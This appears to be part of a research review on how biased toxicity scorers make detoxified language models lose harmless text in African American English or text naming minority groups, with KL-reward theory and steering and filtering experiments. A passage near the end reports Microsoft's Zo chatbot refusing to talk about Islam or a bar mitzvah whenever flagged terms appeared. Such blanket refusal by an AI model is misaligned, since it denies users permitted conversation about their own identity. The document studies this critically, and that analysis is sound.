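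Comparisons of detoxification methods have the same weakness. UDDIA, a method from late 2022, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 0.332, but the same texts scored 0.236 a few months later. The published comparison used scores for older methods copied from an earlier paper, and after rescoring, UDDIA did worse relative to those methods than before. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' texts, record the date of scoring and rescore everything they compare.

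Retraining a scorer can also lower the scores it gives to harmless text that names a minority group, as happened between versions 1 and 6. A language model's measured toxicity may then drop because the scorer produces fewer false positives, with no change in what the model writes. The totals that Pozzobon and colleagues report do not show how much of the decline is due to this.

The survey by Hartmann and colleagues indicates how much research depends on these scores. Of the 241 papers it covers, 18 critique Perspective, 83 test it as a classifier, 50 use it to study online discussions, 61 use it to evaluate language models and 29 use it to filter training data. Hartmann and colleagues also report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention, so a filter that sent it whole web pages would have judged each page by its opening lines.

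Their release of 5.9 million scores covers 77 public datasets. It includes record numbers but not the texts, which researchers must get from the original datasets. After Perspective closes, researchers can still use the release to compare scores for comments about different groups, or to test how closely a new scorer's results match Perspective's. They will not be able to change one identity term in a sentence and rescore it with Perspective, so audits of that kind will have to use scorers that are still running.

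## Theory: how training against a flawed score removes harmless text

An audit shows how a scorer rates existing texts. Using the score as a reward also affects which texts the language model writes after training. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, an exact formula gives the policy that training aims for. It depends on the base model's probabilities, the reward and the penalty's weight β, but not on whether a text is actually toxic. If a scorer gives harmless text that names a group too high a toxicity score, the text earns a lower reward, and training makes it rarer, just as it does with insults.

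### The policy that training aims for

Fix one prompt, and let $y$ be a complete continuation of it. The base model writes $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$, the policy writes it with probability $\pi(y)$, and $r(y)$ is its reward. The aim is to find the policy that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \; - \; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence. The policy's probabilities must also add up to 1. The standard way to impose this condition is to add the term $\lambda\left(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1\right)$, where λ is an unknown number, and to set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

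$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\log \pi(y)$ gives $\log \pi_0(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every text. Taking exponentials gives the optimal policy:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) follows the same steps and describes the result as the base policy tilted by the reward.

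Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that this policy is the only optimum by rewriting $J(\pi)$ as $\beta\left[\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)\right]$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Any change that raises $J$ lowers this divergence, bringing the policy closer to $\pi^*$.

When we compare two texts $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels:

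$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

How much training shifts probability from one text to another depends only on their difference in reward relative to β. A β of 0.1 is therefore a weak restraint when rewards range from 0 to 1, and ten times weaker when they range from 0 to 10. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that the optimal policy gives some probability to everything the base model can write, so in this theory harmless text becomes rare but never impossible.

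*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. If β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, the optimal policy is exactly the base model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. Lowering β to 0.5 squares that probability, which counts the same evidence twice.

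Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing a bad target and failing to reach the target. A biased toxicity scorer produces a bad target, so a better training algorithm would only bring the policy closer to a model that avoids harmless text. They mention this risk, noting that the crowd workers who supply training labels may be biased against certain varieties of language.

### A group that makes up 4% of continuations

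Suppose that all of the base model's continuations are harmless and 4% of them mention a certain group. A scorer gives each continuation that mentions the group 0.60 and every other continuation 0.10. The reward is one minus the score, so a continuation that mentions the group gets a reward of 0.40 and any other gets 0.90.

Real continuations number in the billions, but here it is enough to follow two groups of them. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) shows that when all texts in a group earn the same reward, the optimal policy keeps their relative probabilities and changes only the group's total share. The base model's odds of a mention are 0.04 to 0.96, or 1 to 24. Training multiplies these odds by

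$$\exp\!\left(\frac{0.40 - 0.90}{\beta}\right) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{0.5}{\beta}\right)$$

At a β of 0.5, this factor is 0.37 and the share of mentions falls to about 1.5%. At a β of 0.1, it is 0.0067 and the share falls to about 0.03%. The table also shows what a developer would measure, with the probability of toxicity calculated over the usual 25 continuations.

| | Share of mentions | Average toxicity score | Probability of toxicity |
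|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4% | 0.120 | 64% |
| β = 1 | 2.5% | 0.112 | 46% |
| β = 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.108 | 32% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.03% | 0.100 | 0.7% |

By the usual benchmark, detoxification at a β of 0.1 is a great success, even though neither model ever writes a toxic text.

The KL penalty does little to prevent this. Deleting every mention would raise the KL divergence to only −log 0.96, or about 0.04, because the other 96% of continuations hardly change. For comparison, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, consider divergences of up to 10 when they compare training methods, and treat larger ones as a sign of overfitting. A model can therefore lose almost everything it would have written about a small group while its divergence stays very small. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*,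 give the common view that a small divergence means a model has largely kept its abilities, which may be true on average but need not hold for text about a small group.

The formula also predicts the loss gap. For a text of $T$ tokens, the loss per token rises by

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\log Z - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

At a β of 0.1, the loss gap per token is 0.25 for a 20-token mention, which raises perplexity by about 28%, but only 0.025 for a 200-token mention. In both cases, the policy writes the text about 140 times less often than the base model did. A small loss gap on long texts therefore doesn't rule out strong suppression if the reward applies to the text as a whole.

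Some developers may prefer a reward of 1 for any text that scores below a cut-off and 0 for the rest. With a cut-off of 0.5, the difference in reward between the two kinds of text doubles from 0.5 to 1, and at a β of 0.1, mentions fall to about two in a million. With a cut-off of 0.7, both kinds of text earn 1, and the share of mentions does not change. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the optimal policy for such a reward approaches the base model with all rejected texts removed and the rest in their original proportions. Likewise, a model that perfectly fitted filtered training data would match the unfiltered data with the texts rejected at the filter's threshold removed. Results from data filtering can therefore also indicate the direction in which a reward would push a model.

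### Picking the least toxic of ten samples

If a developer instead keeps the least toxic of ten continuations from the base model, a mention in the 4% example can win only if all ten contain one. The probability of this is

$$0.04^{10} \approx 10^{-14}$$

or about one in 95 trillion. Even with two samples, only 0.16% of the outputs would mention the group. Beirami and colleagues give an example of the same kind, in which two outcomes are equally likely and the worse one survives with probability $1/2^n$ after a choice among $n$ samples. To get the same share of mentions from a reward, β would have to be about 0.017.

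Beirami and colleagues also give a formula for the general case. Let $F(y)$ be the base model's probability of a text whose reward is no higher than that of $y$, and $F^-(y)$ its probability of a text whose reward is strictly lower. If no two texts have the same reward, the selected text is $y$ with probability

$$F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

For an individually improbable text, this multiplies the base probability by about $n F(y)^{n-1}$. With ten samples, a text with the median score becomes about 50 times rarer. Only the roughly 23% of texts with the lowest toxicity scores become more common.

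The selection depends only on the order of the scores, while the effect of a reward also depends on the size of the gaps between them. If every mention scored 0.11 and everything else scored 0.10, selection would still remove all mentions from the output, but a reward with a β of 0.1 would lower their share only from 4% to 3.6%.

Real scores for mentions and other text overlap, which weakens both effects. Suppose that half of the mentions score 0.10, like all other text, and the other half score 0.60. Training at a β of 0.1 then lowers the share of mentions to about 2%, instead of 0.03%. Picking the lowest-scoring of ten samples also leaves about 2%, if ties are broken at random. The remaining mentions are those the scorer rates correctly, so the model still writes about the group in a narrower range of ways.

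How much protection this gives depends on the scorer. Even in the improved version of Perspective, Borkan and colleagues found little overlap between the scores of harmless template sentences containing "gay" and those of other harmless sentences. Selection among ten samples would therefore remove most sentences with that word.

### Steering and the reward formula

GeDi, the steering method of Krause and colleagues, multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate token by the probability of "non-toxic" raised to a power ω. For any probability $p$,

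$$p^{\omega} = \exp(\omega \log p)$$

The factor $p^\omega$ has the same form as $\exp(r/\beta)$ in the optimal policy, with $\log p$ as the reward and $\omega$ in place of $1/\beta$. GeDi's default power of 30 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.03. Xu and colleagues had to lower the power to 0.3 (a $\beta$ of about 3.3) to measure perplexity, because the default made it almost infinite.

The two rewards differ slightly because GeDi uses the logarithm of the non-toxic probability and the 4% example uses the probability itself. When toxicity scores are low, the rewards differ almost only by a constant. As the score approaches 1, the logarithm falls without limit, so text that the scorer is almost certain is toxic gets a much heavier penalty under GeDi than in the 4% example.

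Other steering methods fit the same pattern. In *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*, Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) describe GeDi, DExperts and the later method RAD as adding a multiple of an estimated reward to the base model's logits. Logits are the logarithms of the model's token probabilities, up to a constant, so adding to them multiplies the probabilities. The paper calls this multiple β, but it is the strength of steering, so it corresponds to 1/β here.

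This common form is a reason to expect results from steering experiments to apply to reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues treat reinforcement learning and steering as two ways of approximating a target distribution. If steering with a biased scorer makes a model avoid harmless text about a group, training with that scorer's output as the reward should tend to do the same. The argument does not directly cover further training on non-toxic comments, because that training targets the distribution of those comments.

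The size of the effect carries over less well, because GeDi works token by token and the reward formula applies to complete texts. To sample from the optimal policy one token at a time, the weight for a candidate token $x_t$ would have to be

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right) \,\middle|\, x_{\le t}\right]$$

This is the average of $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ over all the ways the base model might finish the text after that token. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a network to estimate this average because there are too many possible endings to compute it exactly. GeDi instead classifies the unfinished text as it stands. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) cautions that an arbitrary scorer may not supply the values that the exact token-level formula requires.

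With a high power, steering can suppress a word far more than a reward of the same nominal strength would. Suppose the base model is equally likely to continue a sentence with "gay" or with "tall". After "tall", the scorer gives every ending a 0.9 probability of being non-toxic. After "gay", it gives half of the endings 0.9 and half 0.3, an average of 0.6. If GeDi's classifier returns these averages, a power of 30 makes "gay" about 190,000 times less likely than "tall". Under the exact formula, "gay" is about half as likely as "tall", because the policy can still choose the endings that score well.

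Mudgal and colleagues train a network to predict the average reward of the finished text from an unfinished one, which avoids having to classify unfinished text. Their method then samples from the exact optimum of an objective that applies to each token separately. This differs from the optimum for the whole text because the method uses the exponential of the average reward, while the whole-text optimum requires the average of the exponentiated rewards.

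Krause and colleagues found that their detoxified model sometimes stopped in mid-sentence, probably because the classifier could not classify a text as non-toxic with confidence until the text ended. They fixed this by adding a prior assumption that the text is non-toxic. GeDi also divides the evidence by the length of the text so far and removes some low-rated tokens. The reward formula never removes tokens, because it never sets a probability to zero.

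### Where training may depart from the formula

The formula describes an optimum that training may not reach. If training stops early, the policy stays closer to the base model and loses less of the harmless text than the formula predicts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a certain distance. A published β may therefore be a poor guide to how far training moved the policy from the base model.

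Training can also remove more than the formula predicts. A language model has a limited number of parameters and may be unable to represent the optimal policy. Training then leads to the best approximation the model can represent. Dymetman illustrates the problem with five possible texts, three with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. One policy keeps the three good texts in almost their original proportions but produces bad texts 7% of the time. Another produces bad texts only 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single good text. When β is small enough, the second policy scores better on the objective. Detoxification could therefore remove varied text that the scorer rates as low in toxicity, in addition to text whose toxicity it overrates.

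How well a given β preserves variety seems to depend on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested values from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small language model trained on problems with checkable answers. At 0.3, the diversity of correct solutions was 0.93 on the PantryPlan task, about the same as before training, but only 0.10 on the MathIR task. These experiments did not involve toxicity, but they suggest that researchers cannot infer the amount of suppression from β alone.

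Steering and reinforcement learning also differ in exploration. Steering evaluates candidate tokens whenever the model writes, whereas reinforcement learning uses only the texts that the policy happens to produce. Suppose that each training step uses 500 continuations. In the 4% example, about 20 of them mention the group at first, which gives the policy plenty of feedback about mentions. If harmless AAE makes up one in 100,000 continuations, it would appear only about once every 200 steps. The reward might then have little direct effect on it, and the policy would keep more of it than the formula predicts.

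But limited exploration can also make suppression harder to reverse. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on image generators, notes that the KL penalty acts only on samples the model still produces. If training overshoots early and makes mentions much rarer than is optimal, the model may produce too few of them for the penalty to restore their share.

Finally, the formula applies to each prompt separately, while a developer trains one set of parameters to optimise an average over many prompts. Beirami and colleagues acknowledge this gap. A model trained on prompts about sport might learn to avoid a group's name everywhere, or only in text about sport. Steering experiments cannot show which would happen, because they apply the scorer anew to each prompt.

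### When harmless text should survive

A scorer's bias doesn't change the trained policy if it adds the same error to every available continuation of a prompt, even if the error differs between prompts. Suppose that all continuations of a prompt in AAE score 0.4 too high. Each reward falls by 0.4, which multiplies every probability by $\exp(-0.4/\beta)$, and dividing by $Z$ removes that factor. The error also doesn't change which of ten samples for the prompt scores as least toxic, since their ranking stays the same.

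The error cancels only if all the continuations share it. If the base model can answer the AAE prompt in mainstream English and the scorer rates that answer correctly, the policy will shift towards mainstream English. A constant error also doesn't cancel when a developer filters training data, because the filter compares each document with a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the filter will remove a document that should score 0.05 but scores 0.45, regardless of the other documents' scores.

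Training should also not suppress a topic when the prompt forces it. If every continuation that the base model can write mentions the group, training has nothing else to favour. This protection requires a prompt that leaves almost no alternative. Suppose that 99% of the base model's replies mention the group and score 0.60, while the remaining 1% are refusals that score 0.10. At a β of 0.1, training raises the share of refusals from 1% to 60%. If the base model had refused only once in 10,000 replies, the trained model would refuse about 1.5% of the time.

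Even when a prompt fully determines the topic, the wording can vary. Among harmless answers to a question about gay people, training favours those that the scorer rates least toxic, perhaps because they use the word "gay" less often. A test that only counts whether the model stays on topic would miss this change in wording.

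## Experiments that steer or fine-tune a model away from toxic text

In theory, a scorer's false positives reduce how much harmless text a detoxified model writes about the affected groups. To measure this effect, Xu and colleagues detoxified GPT-2 medium in four ways and tested it on harmless tweets, some in African American English (AAE) and some that mention minorities. DAPT trained the model further on non-toxic comments, while PPLM, GeDi and filtering (keeping the least toxic of ten continuations) used a toxicity classifier to influence the output. None of the four methods used the toxicity score as a reward.

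### The methods and the test tweets

Xu and colleagues used the Civil Comments dataset for all four methods. They took the settings from each method's original paper, except that every model chose each token from the 50 most likely. GeDi's second model was a smaller GPT-2, and filtering used PPLM's classifier.

The dialect test required pairs of AAE and mainstream tweets with the same content. Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020) had published 2,019 such pairs in *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*. They took tweets that a statistical dialect model rated at least 99.9% likely to be AAE and paid crowd workers to rewrite each one in mainstream English. Native AAE speakers reviewed a sample of 156 pairs and judged that the two versions had the same meaning in 90% of them.

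The mainstream half of the data therefore consists of translations by paid workers, not real tweets. The workers adjusted the grammar and spelled out abbreviations. Their instructions were to replace the n-word but keep explicit language that is not specific to AAE. The two halves thus differ in dialect, in how heavily they were edited, and in whether they contain the n-word, which scorers rate as highly toxic. Xu and colleagues used Perspective to separate the toxic pairs from the non-toxic ones, which probably removed many of the tweets with that word from the non-toxic set.

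The identity test used a random sample of 1,000 tweets that Perspective did not rate as toxic, found by searching Twitter for 26 words, including "lesbian", "trans", "latina", "jews" and "muslim". The list includes "blacks" but not "Black", and has no words for disabilities.

### Loss of harmless text, measured by perplexity

DAPT, PPLM and GeDi all made GPT-2 worse at predicting harmless mainstream tweets, and the decline was larger on the AAE and identity tweets. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the mainstream tweets and 4.3 on the identity tweets. On average, a token became about half as likely as before in a mainstream tweet and less than a quarter as likely in an identity tweet.

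These gaps are much larger than the 0.25 per token for a short mention in the 4% example above, where the loss on other harmless text falls slightly. PPLM made the model's predictions worse in general, so at most about 0.72 per token, the difference between its two loss gaps, can reflect a bias against identity terms.

Some of that difference may also come from the choice of tweets. Groenwold and colleagues removed hashtags and emoji and kept only tweets of at least 15 words, while Xu and colleagues don't mention doing this for the identity tweets. A closer comparison would use tweets from the same search without identity terms, or the same tweets with the terms replaced. The dialect test avoids this problem because its tweets are paired.

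Xu and colleagues also varied GeDi's strength by changing ω, the power to which it raises the non-toxic probability. Without GeDi, perplexity was about three times as high on AAE tweets as on their mainstream equivalents. As ω increased, the ratio rose to about 400. If mainstream perplexity were 100, AAE perplexity would then be 40,000, which is not much better than guessing at random among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens.

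The 400-fold perplexity ratio between the dialects depends heavily on the chosen steering strength, ω. GeDi raises a probability to the power ω, which multiplies its logarithm by ω. Because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, a steady increase in ω can make the ratio grow exponentially. The difference in loss between the dialects grew from about 1.1 to 6.0 per token.

Xu and colleagues used the reduced ω of 0.3 to compare GeDi with the other methods. At the default ω, GeDi's perplexity is nearly infinite, which happens whenever a model gives almost no probability to words that a person wrote. The text GeDi generates at that setting could still make sense.

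Perplexity and human ratings of fluency disagree in *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (Kwak, Kim and Hwang, 2022). On non-toxic continuations of toxic prompts, the paper reports a perplexity of 59 for GPT-2, 96 for DExperts, 160 for its own method and 201 for GeDi. Yet 45 crowd workers rated text from the paper's method as more fluent than text from DExperts.

### What crowd workers preferred

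Xu and colleagues therefore also asked people to judge what the models wrote. They took the first half of 50 AAE tweets and 50 mainstream tweets and had the models continue each for 30 tokens. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a prompt with two continuations, one from the original GPT-2 and one from a detoxified version chosen at random. Three workers judged each example, and they answered four questions:

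- Toxicity: which continuation is less rude, disrespectful or unreasonable?
- Topicality: which one follows more logically from the prompt?
- Fluency: which one is more coherent, even if its grammar is imperfect?
- Style: which one better matches the prompt's tone, word choice and grammar?

All four methods produced less toxic text than the original model, though filtering did so less reliably. GPT-2 rarely continues a toxic prompt with non-toxic text, so the ten samples that filtering chose from were often all toxic. The methods usually also lowered the quality of the text. More than 80% of the workers found GeDi's text less topical than the original GPT-2's, and every method except DAPT made the text less fluent.

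Quality fell further on AAE prompts by all three measures, and it fell most in topicality. Every detoxified model tended to change the subject. Workers preferred GeDi's continuation for topicality half as often on AAE prompts as on mainstream ones. In one published example, an AAE prompt describes a confrontation with a man who had disrespected a woman, and GeDi continues it with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

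The original GPT-2 was already weaker in AAE. When Groenwold and colleagues directly compared continuations from the smallest GPT-2, workers preferred the quality of the mainstream prompt's continuation 54.5% of the time and that of the AAE prompt's continuation 32.8% of the time. The detoxified models in the later study lost to GPT-2 more often on AAE prompts even though GPT-2 was also worse on those prompts.

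But the study is small. If each prompt led to only one comparison, the workers judged each method on about 12 prompts per dialect, so a single prompt could shift a method's result by eight percentage points. Xu and colleagues also do not say whether the workers spoke AAE, which matters for judging style and fluency. They told the workers that the study concerned the limitations of detoxified systems, but not which system wrote each continuation.

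Some of the prompts were toxic or contained words that scorers penalise. The AAE prompt in the published example includes a reclaimed form of the n-word, which the translator replaced with "guy" in the mainstream version. A detoxified model that changes the subject after that word may be reacting to the word rather than to AAE grammar. Separate results for prompts without such words would show how much of the loss in topicality remains.

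The human study did not cover identity terms, and Xu and colleagues did not count how often the detoxified models mentioned gay people or Muslims. The perplexity test shows that the models became worse at predicting text that mentions these groups, so they would probably write less of it.

### Whether biased training data explains the results

Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to spurious features in the training data, which correlate with the toxic label but do not make a text toxic. They argue that sampling and annotation bias cause the classifier or the fine-tuned model to avoid both the dialect and the topics. They tested several methods to show that the bias comes from the data rather than from any one technique.

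The experiment shows that detoxification caused the additional damage, because it compares the same GPT-2 on the same tweets before and after. It is less certain whether biased labels were responsible, since all four methods used the same comments. Repeating the experiment with a scorer that does not overrate the toxicity of AAE or identity terms would test this. If the additional loss on AAE tweets remained, biased labels could not be its cause. A run with randomly shuffled labels would also show how much damage the methods do when the classifier has learned nothing about toxicity.

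The main competing explanation is that the training and test texts differ in kind. Civil Comments consists of comments on news sites, and the test tweets are much more informal. Xu and colleagues think this difference explains part of the drop in performance on mainstream tweets, and it could cause a larger drop on AAE tweets. DAPT, for example, makes a model worse at handling whatever is rare in the non-toxic comments. If few commenters on those sites wrote AAE, the model would get worse at AAE even if every label were correct.

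This explanation works less well for PPLM and GeDi, which rely on a contrast between toxic and non-toxic comments. Both kinds come from the same sites, so features common to all news comments should largely cancel out. But a classifier may give unreliable scores to text unlike its training data, and if those scores are raised to a high power, even random errors in them would damage the predictions.

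The evidence for spurious features is stronger for identity terms than for AAE. Annotators of Civil Comments marked comments about gay and lesbian people as toxic much more often than comments in general, so a classifier trained on these labels could learn to associate the topic with toxicity. Dixon and colleagues had shown, with other data, that changing this balance reduces the bias. For AAE, Xu and colleagues cite an audit by Sap and colleagues that found biased labels in collections of tweets, but they do not show that the labels in Civil Comments have the same bias.

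The effect of GeDi's strength, ω, does not establish that the classifier overrates the toxicity of AAE. Such a bias should widen the gap between the dialects as ω increases, but the gap would also widen if GeDi damaged all predictions and AAE, which GPT-2 already predicts poorly, were more fragile. The translated tweets may also contribute to the gap, because their edited prose is closer to ordinary web text. They cannot explain the whole gap, however, because Welbl and colleagues used real tweets in both dialects and also found a larger loss on AAE in their detoxified models.

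Using Perspective to select the test tweets could bias the results in either direction. It removed the harmless tweets that it wrongly scores as toxic. A classifier trained on Civil Comments probably makes many of the same mistakes, so the test may leave out the tweets that detoxification suppresses most. But Perspective also misses much hate speech that contains no insults or slurs. Some of the 1,000 tweets with words such as "jews" or "muslims" may therefore be hateful, and a detoxified model should assign those a lower probability.

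A 2023 experiment comes closer to the missing control. Madhavan, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *CFL*, fine-tuned the small GPT-2 and OPT, a similar model from Meta, with a penalty designed to ignore spurious features. This is training against a score, so it is closer to reinforcement learning than steering is. To find out how much a word contributes to toxicity, they replaced it with other words that fit the sentence and recorded how far a classifier's score fell. With $f(s)$ for the score of a sentence $s$, the effect of a word $w$ is

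$$\mathrm{ATE}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{s \text{ containing } w}\Big[f(s) - \mathbb{E}_{w'}\, f(s \text{ with } w' \text{ in place of } w)\Big]$$

A word's average treatment effect (ATE) is the average drop in a sentence's toxicity score when that word is replaced. In one example, a sentence calling people of one gender stupid scores 0.92. Replacing the gender word lowers the average score to 0.88, so its effect is 0.04. Replacing "stupid" lowers it to 0.05, an effect of 0.87. The penalty for a whole text is either the largest of its words' effects or their sum.

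Madhavan and colleagues report a smaller loss gap on sentences about protected groups than Welbl and colleagues found for their own models, as one would expect if spurious features cause suppression. But the two teams used different base models and methods, and Madhavan and colleagues did not also train a model with the uncorrected classifier, which would have isolated the effect of the correction.

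Madhavan and colleagues also detoxified their models only mildly. On non-toxic prompts, OPT's probability of toxicity fell from 0.237 to 0.120, but on toxic prompts it stayed at 0.966. The weaker intervention alone may explain the smaller loss gap. The correction can fail if it replaces one identity term with another that the classifier also overrates, since the difference between their toxicity scores will be small. They do not claim to have eliminated the bias, and they did not test AAE.

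### The harms and the Zo chatbot

Xu and colleagues warn that AAE speakers may have to switch to mainstream English for a detoxified system to understand them. They call this a microaggression and expect it to discourage people from using such systems. They also argue that a system that avoids a person's identity can lead that person to internalise the stigma, with lasting effects on health, and that a system limited to mainstream English reinforces the belief that AAE is incorrect. These are predictions, based partly on research into stigma. The experiment included no users trying to do a task with a detoxified model.

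Their real-world example is Zo, a Microsoft chatbot they describe as detoxified, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam. The original report is Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, whose author had chatted with Zo for over a year. Zo refused to talk about religion when she wrote that she sometimes got bullied for being Muslim, but responded with sympathy when she left out the word "Muslim". It also rejected a remark about a bar mitzvah but gave a friendly answer to one about going to church on Sunday.

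According to the report, Zo gave a stock refusal whenever a message contained a flagged term, whatever the context. These terms included the names of American politicians and, for a time, Iraq and Iran. Microsoft told Quartz that Zo used machine learning, semantic models, rules and human input, but declined to explain why terms such as "bar mitzvah" caused a refusal. Shortly after the enquiry, Zo's reactions to some of the terms softened.

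The evidence suggests that Microsoft chose topics for Zo to avoid. Zo already refused to discuss Brexit and Black Lives Matter when it became available, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*. Microsoft also told Fortune (2016) that Xiaoice, its Chinese chatbot, filtered "a range of topics".

No public account shows that Microsoft used a toxicity score to train or steer its chatbot Zo. Zo illustrates how users experience a chatbot's refusal to talk about their religion, but it is not evidence that detoxification with a biased scorer causes such refusals.

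### Repeats and newer models

Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, ran a related test on GPT-2 Large. They selected 175 prompts with gendered words from RealToxicityPrompts and made a second version of each by swapping the gender. They compared the perplexity of the models' continuations for the two versions. They apparently measured how well another model predicted the generated text, whereas Xu and colleagues measured how well the detoxified model predicted text written by people.

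The table includes a version of UDDIA, the paper's own method, that reduces only toxicity. The last column divides the gap between the genders by the overall perplexity.

| Method | Probability of toxicity | Perplexity | Gap between genders | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 71.4% | 24.6 | 5.50 | 22% |
| PPLM | 70.9% | 35.0 | 10.46 | 30% |
| DAPT | 52.6% | 32.6 | 6.35 | 19% |
| DExperts | 19.7% | 30.8 | 6.26 | 20% |
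| UDDIA | 28.3% | 22.8 | 2.84 | 12% |

The PPLM results support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that they confirmed the findings of Xu and colleagues, since the gap almost doubled. With DAPT and DExperts, however, the gap grew no faster than overall perplexity. Stronger detoxification did not come with a larger gap in this test, since DExperts lowered toxicity far more than PPLM did but widened the gap far less.

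UDDIA uses the toxicity classifier from PPLM but adjusts a small set of the language model's parameters during generation. It narrowed the perplexity gap while PPLM widened it, which suggests that the steering method matters as well as the scorer. One reason is that UDDIA directly limits perplexity by regenerating a text with a weaker intervention if its perplexity is too high. The steered model could still avoid a topic by writing fluently about something else.

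Studies of newer models have each covered part of the original design. *Contrastive Perplexity for Controlled Generation* (2024) detoxified Mistral-7B and found similar reductions in toxicity for 13 marginalised groups, but it did not measure how much harmless text about each group was lost. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) fine-tuned multilingual models and found that this made them worse at predicting neutral text, but it reported the results by language, not by identity or dialect.

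The damage also varies between models. In *UniDetox* (2025), DExperts at a strength of 1.8 raised perplexity to 69 on GPT-2 XL but only to 26 on OPT-6.7B. The effect sizes in GPT-2 medium are therefore a poor guide to how the same settings would affect another model.

Other studies have tested how later models handle AAE, but without comparing the models before and after detoxification. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) hid parts of AAE texts and of their mainstream equivalents, and found that models usually had more trouble filling in the AAE. Models also removed more toxic language when rewriting AAE in mainstream English than when doing the reverse. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) compare the AAE produced by Llama, Gemma and GPT models with the AAE in people's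 interviews and tweets. They cite earlier work in which GPT models answered speakers of many dialects in mainstream English.

A language model's preference for mainstream English could come from a toxicity scorer, the small share of African American English in the training data, or people's ratings of the model's answers. To separate these causes, researchers would need the model from before detoxification, but companies often do not release that version.

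Researchers could repeat the original experiment on a newer open model because Xu, Wallace and Pathak (2021) published their code for training, generation and perplexity tests. Their scoring script depends on Perspective and will stop working when the service closes, but the perplexity comparison doesn't require a toxicity scorer once the tweets are chosen. Having AAE speakers choose the tweets would also avoid relying on Perspective to decide which ones are harmless.

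## Experiments that filter the training data by toxicity score

Xu and colleagues detoxified GPT-2 after it had learned from unfiltered text. A developer can instead score the documents before training and leave out those that score too high. Welbl and colleagues tested this by training the same 1.4-billion-parameter network from scratch on each of four versions of C4. One was the whole collection, and the other three contained only the documents that passed the Perspective filters at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents. For these models, the score was used only to select training documents, not to steer output or as a reward.

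The thresholds are far below the 0.7 to 0.9 that Welbl and colleagues advise for moderating comments. They warn that Jigsaw focused its bias reduction on high scores, so it may not help a filter with a threshold of 0.05. The audit by Borkan and colleagues supports this concern, since the improved version of Perspective hardly narrowed the gap between harmless sentences with "gay" and other harmless sentences.

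The table shows how often the four models produced at least one toxic text in 25 continuations, and how well they predicted C4 documents that Perspective rates as very unlikely or likely to be toxic.

| Training data | Probability of toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Probability of toxicity, toxic prompts | Loss on documents scoring below 0.1 | Loss on documents scoring 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
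| All of C4 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Filtered at 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Filtered at 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Filtering the training data lowered measured toxicity, but filtering the output of the model trained on unfiltered data lowered it more. Output filtering reduced that model's probability of toxicity on non-toxic prompts to 0.05.

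With the strictest filter, the loss rose by 0.90 on the high-scoring documents and by 0.17 on the low-scoring ones. The first increase is partly intended, since a detoxified model should assign low probability to insults, but the second means that the model also got worse at predicting text that nobody wanted to remove. Overall, the model trained with the strictest filter predicted C4 about as well as an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters. It did worse than that smaller model on LAMBADA, a test of predicting words from a long context, with 34.9% accuracy against 41.9%.

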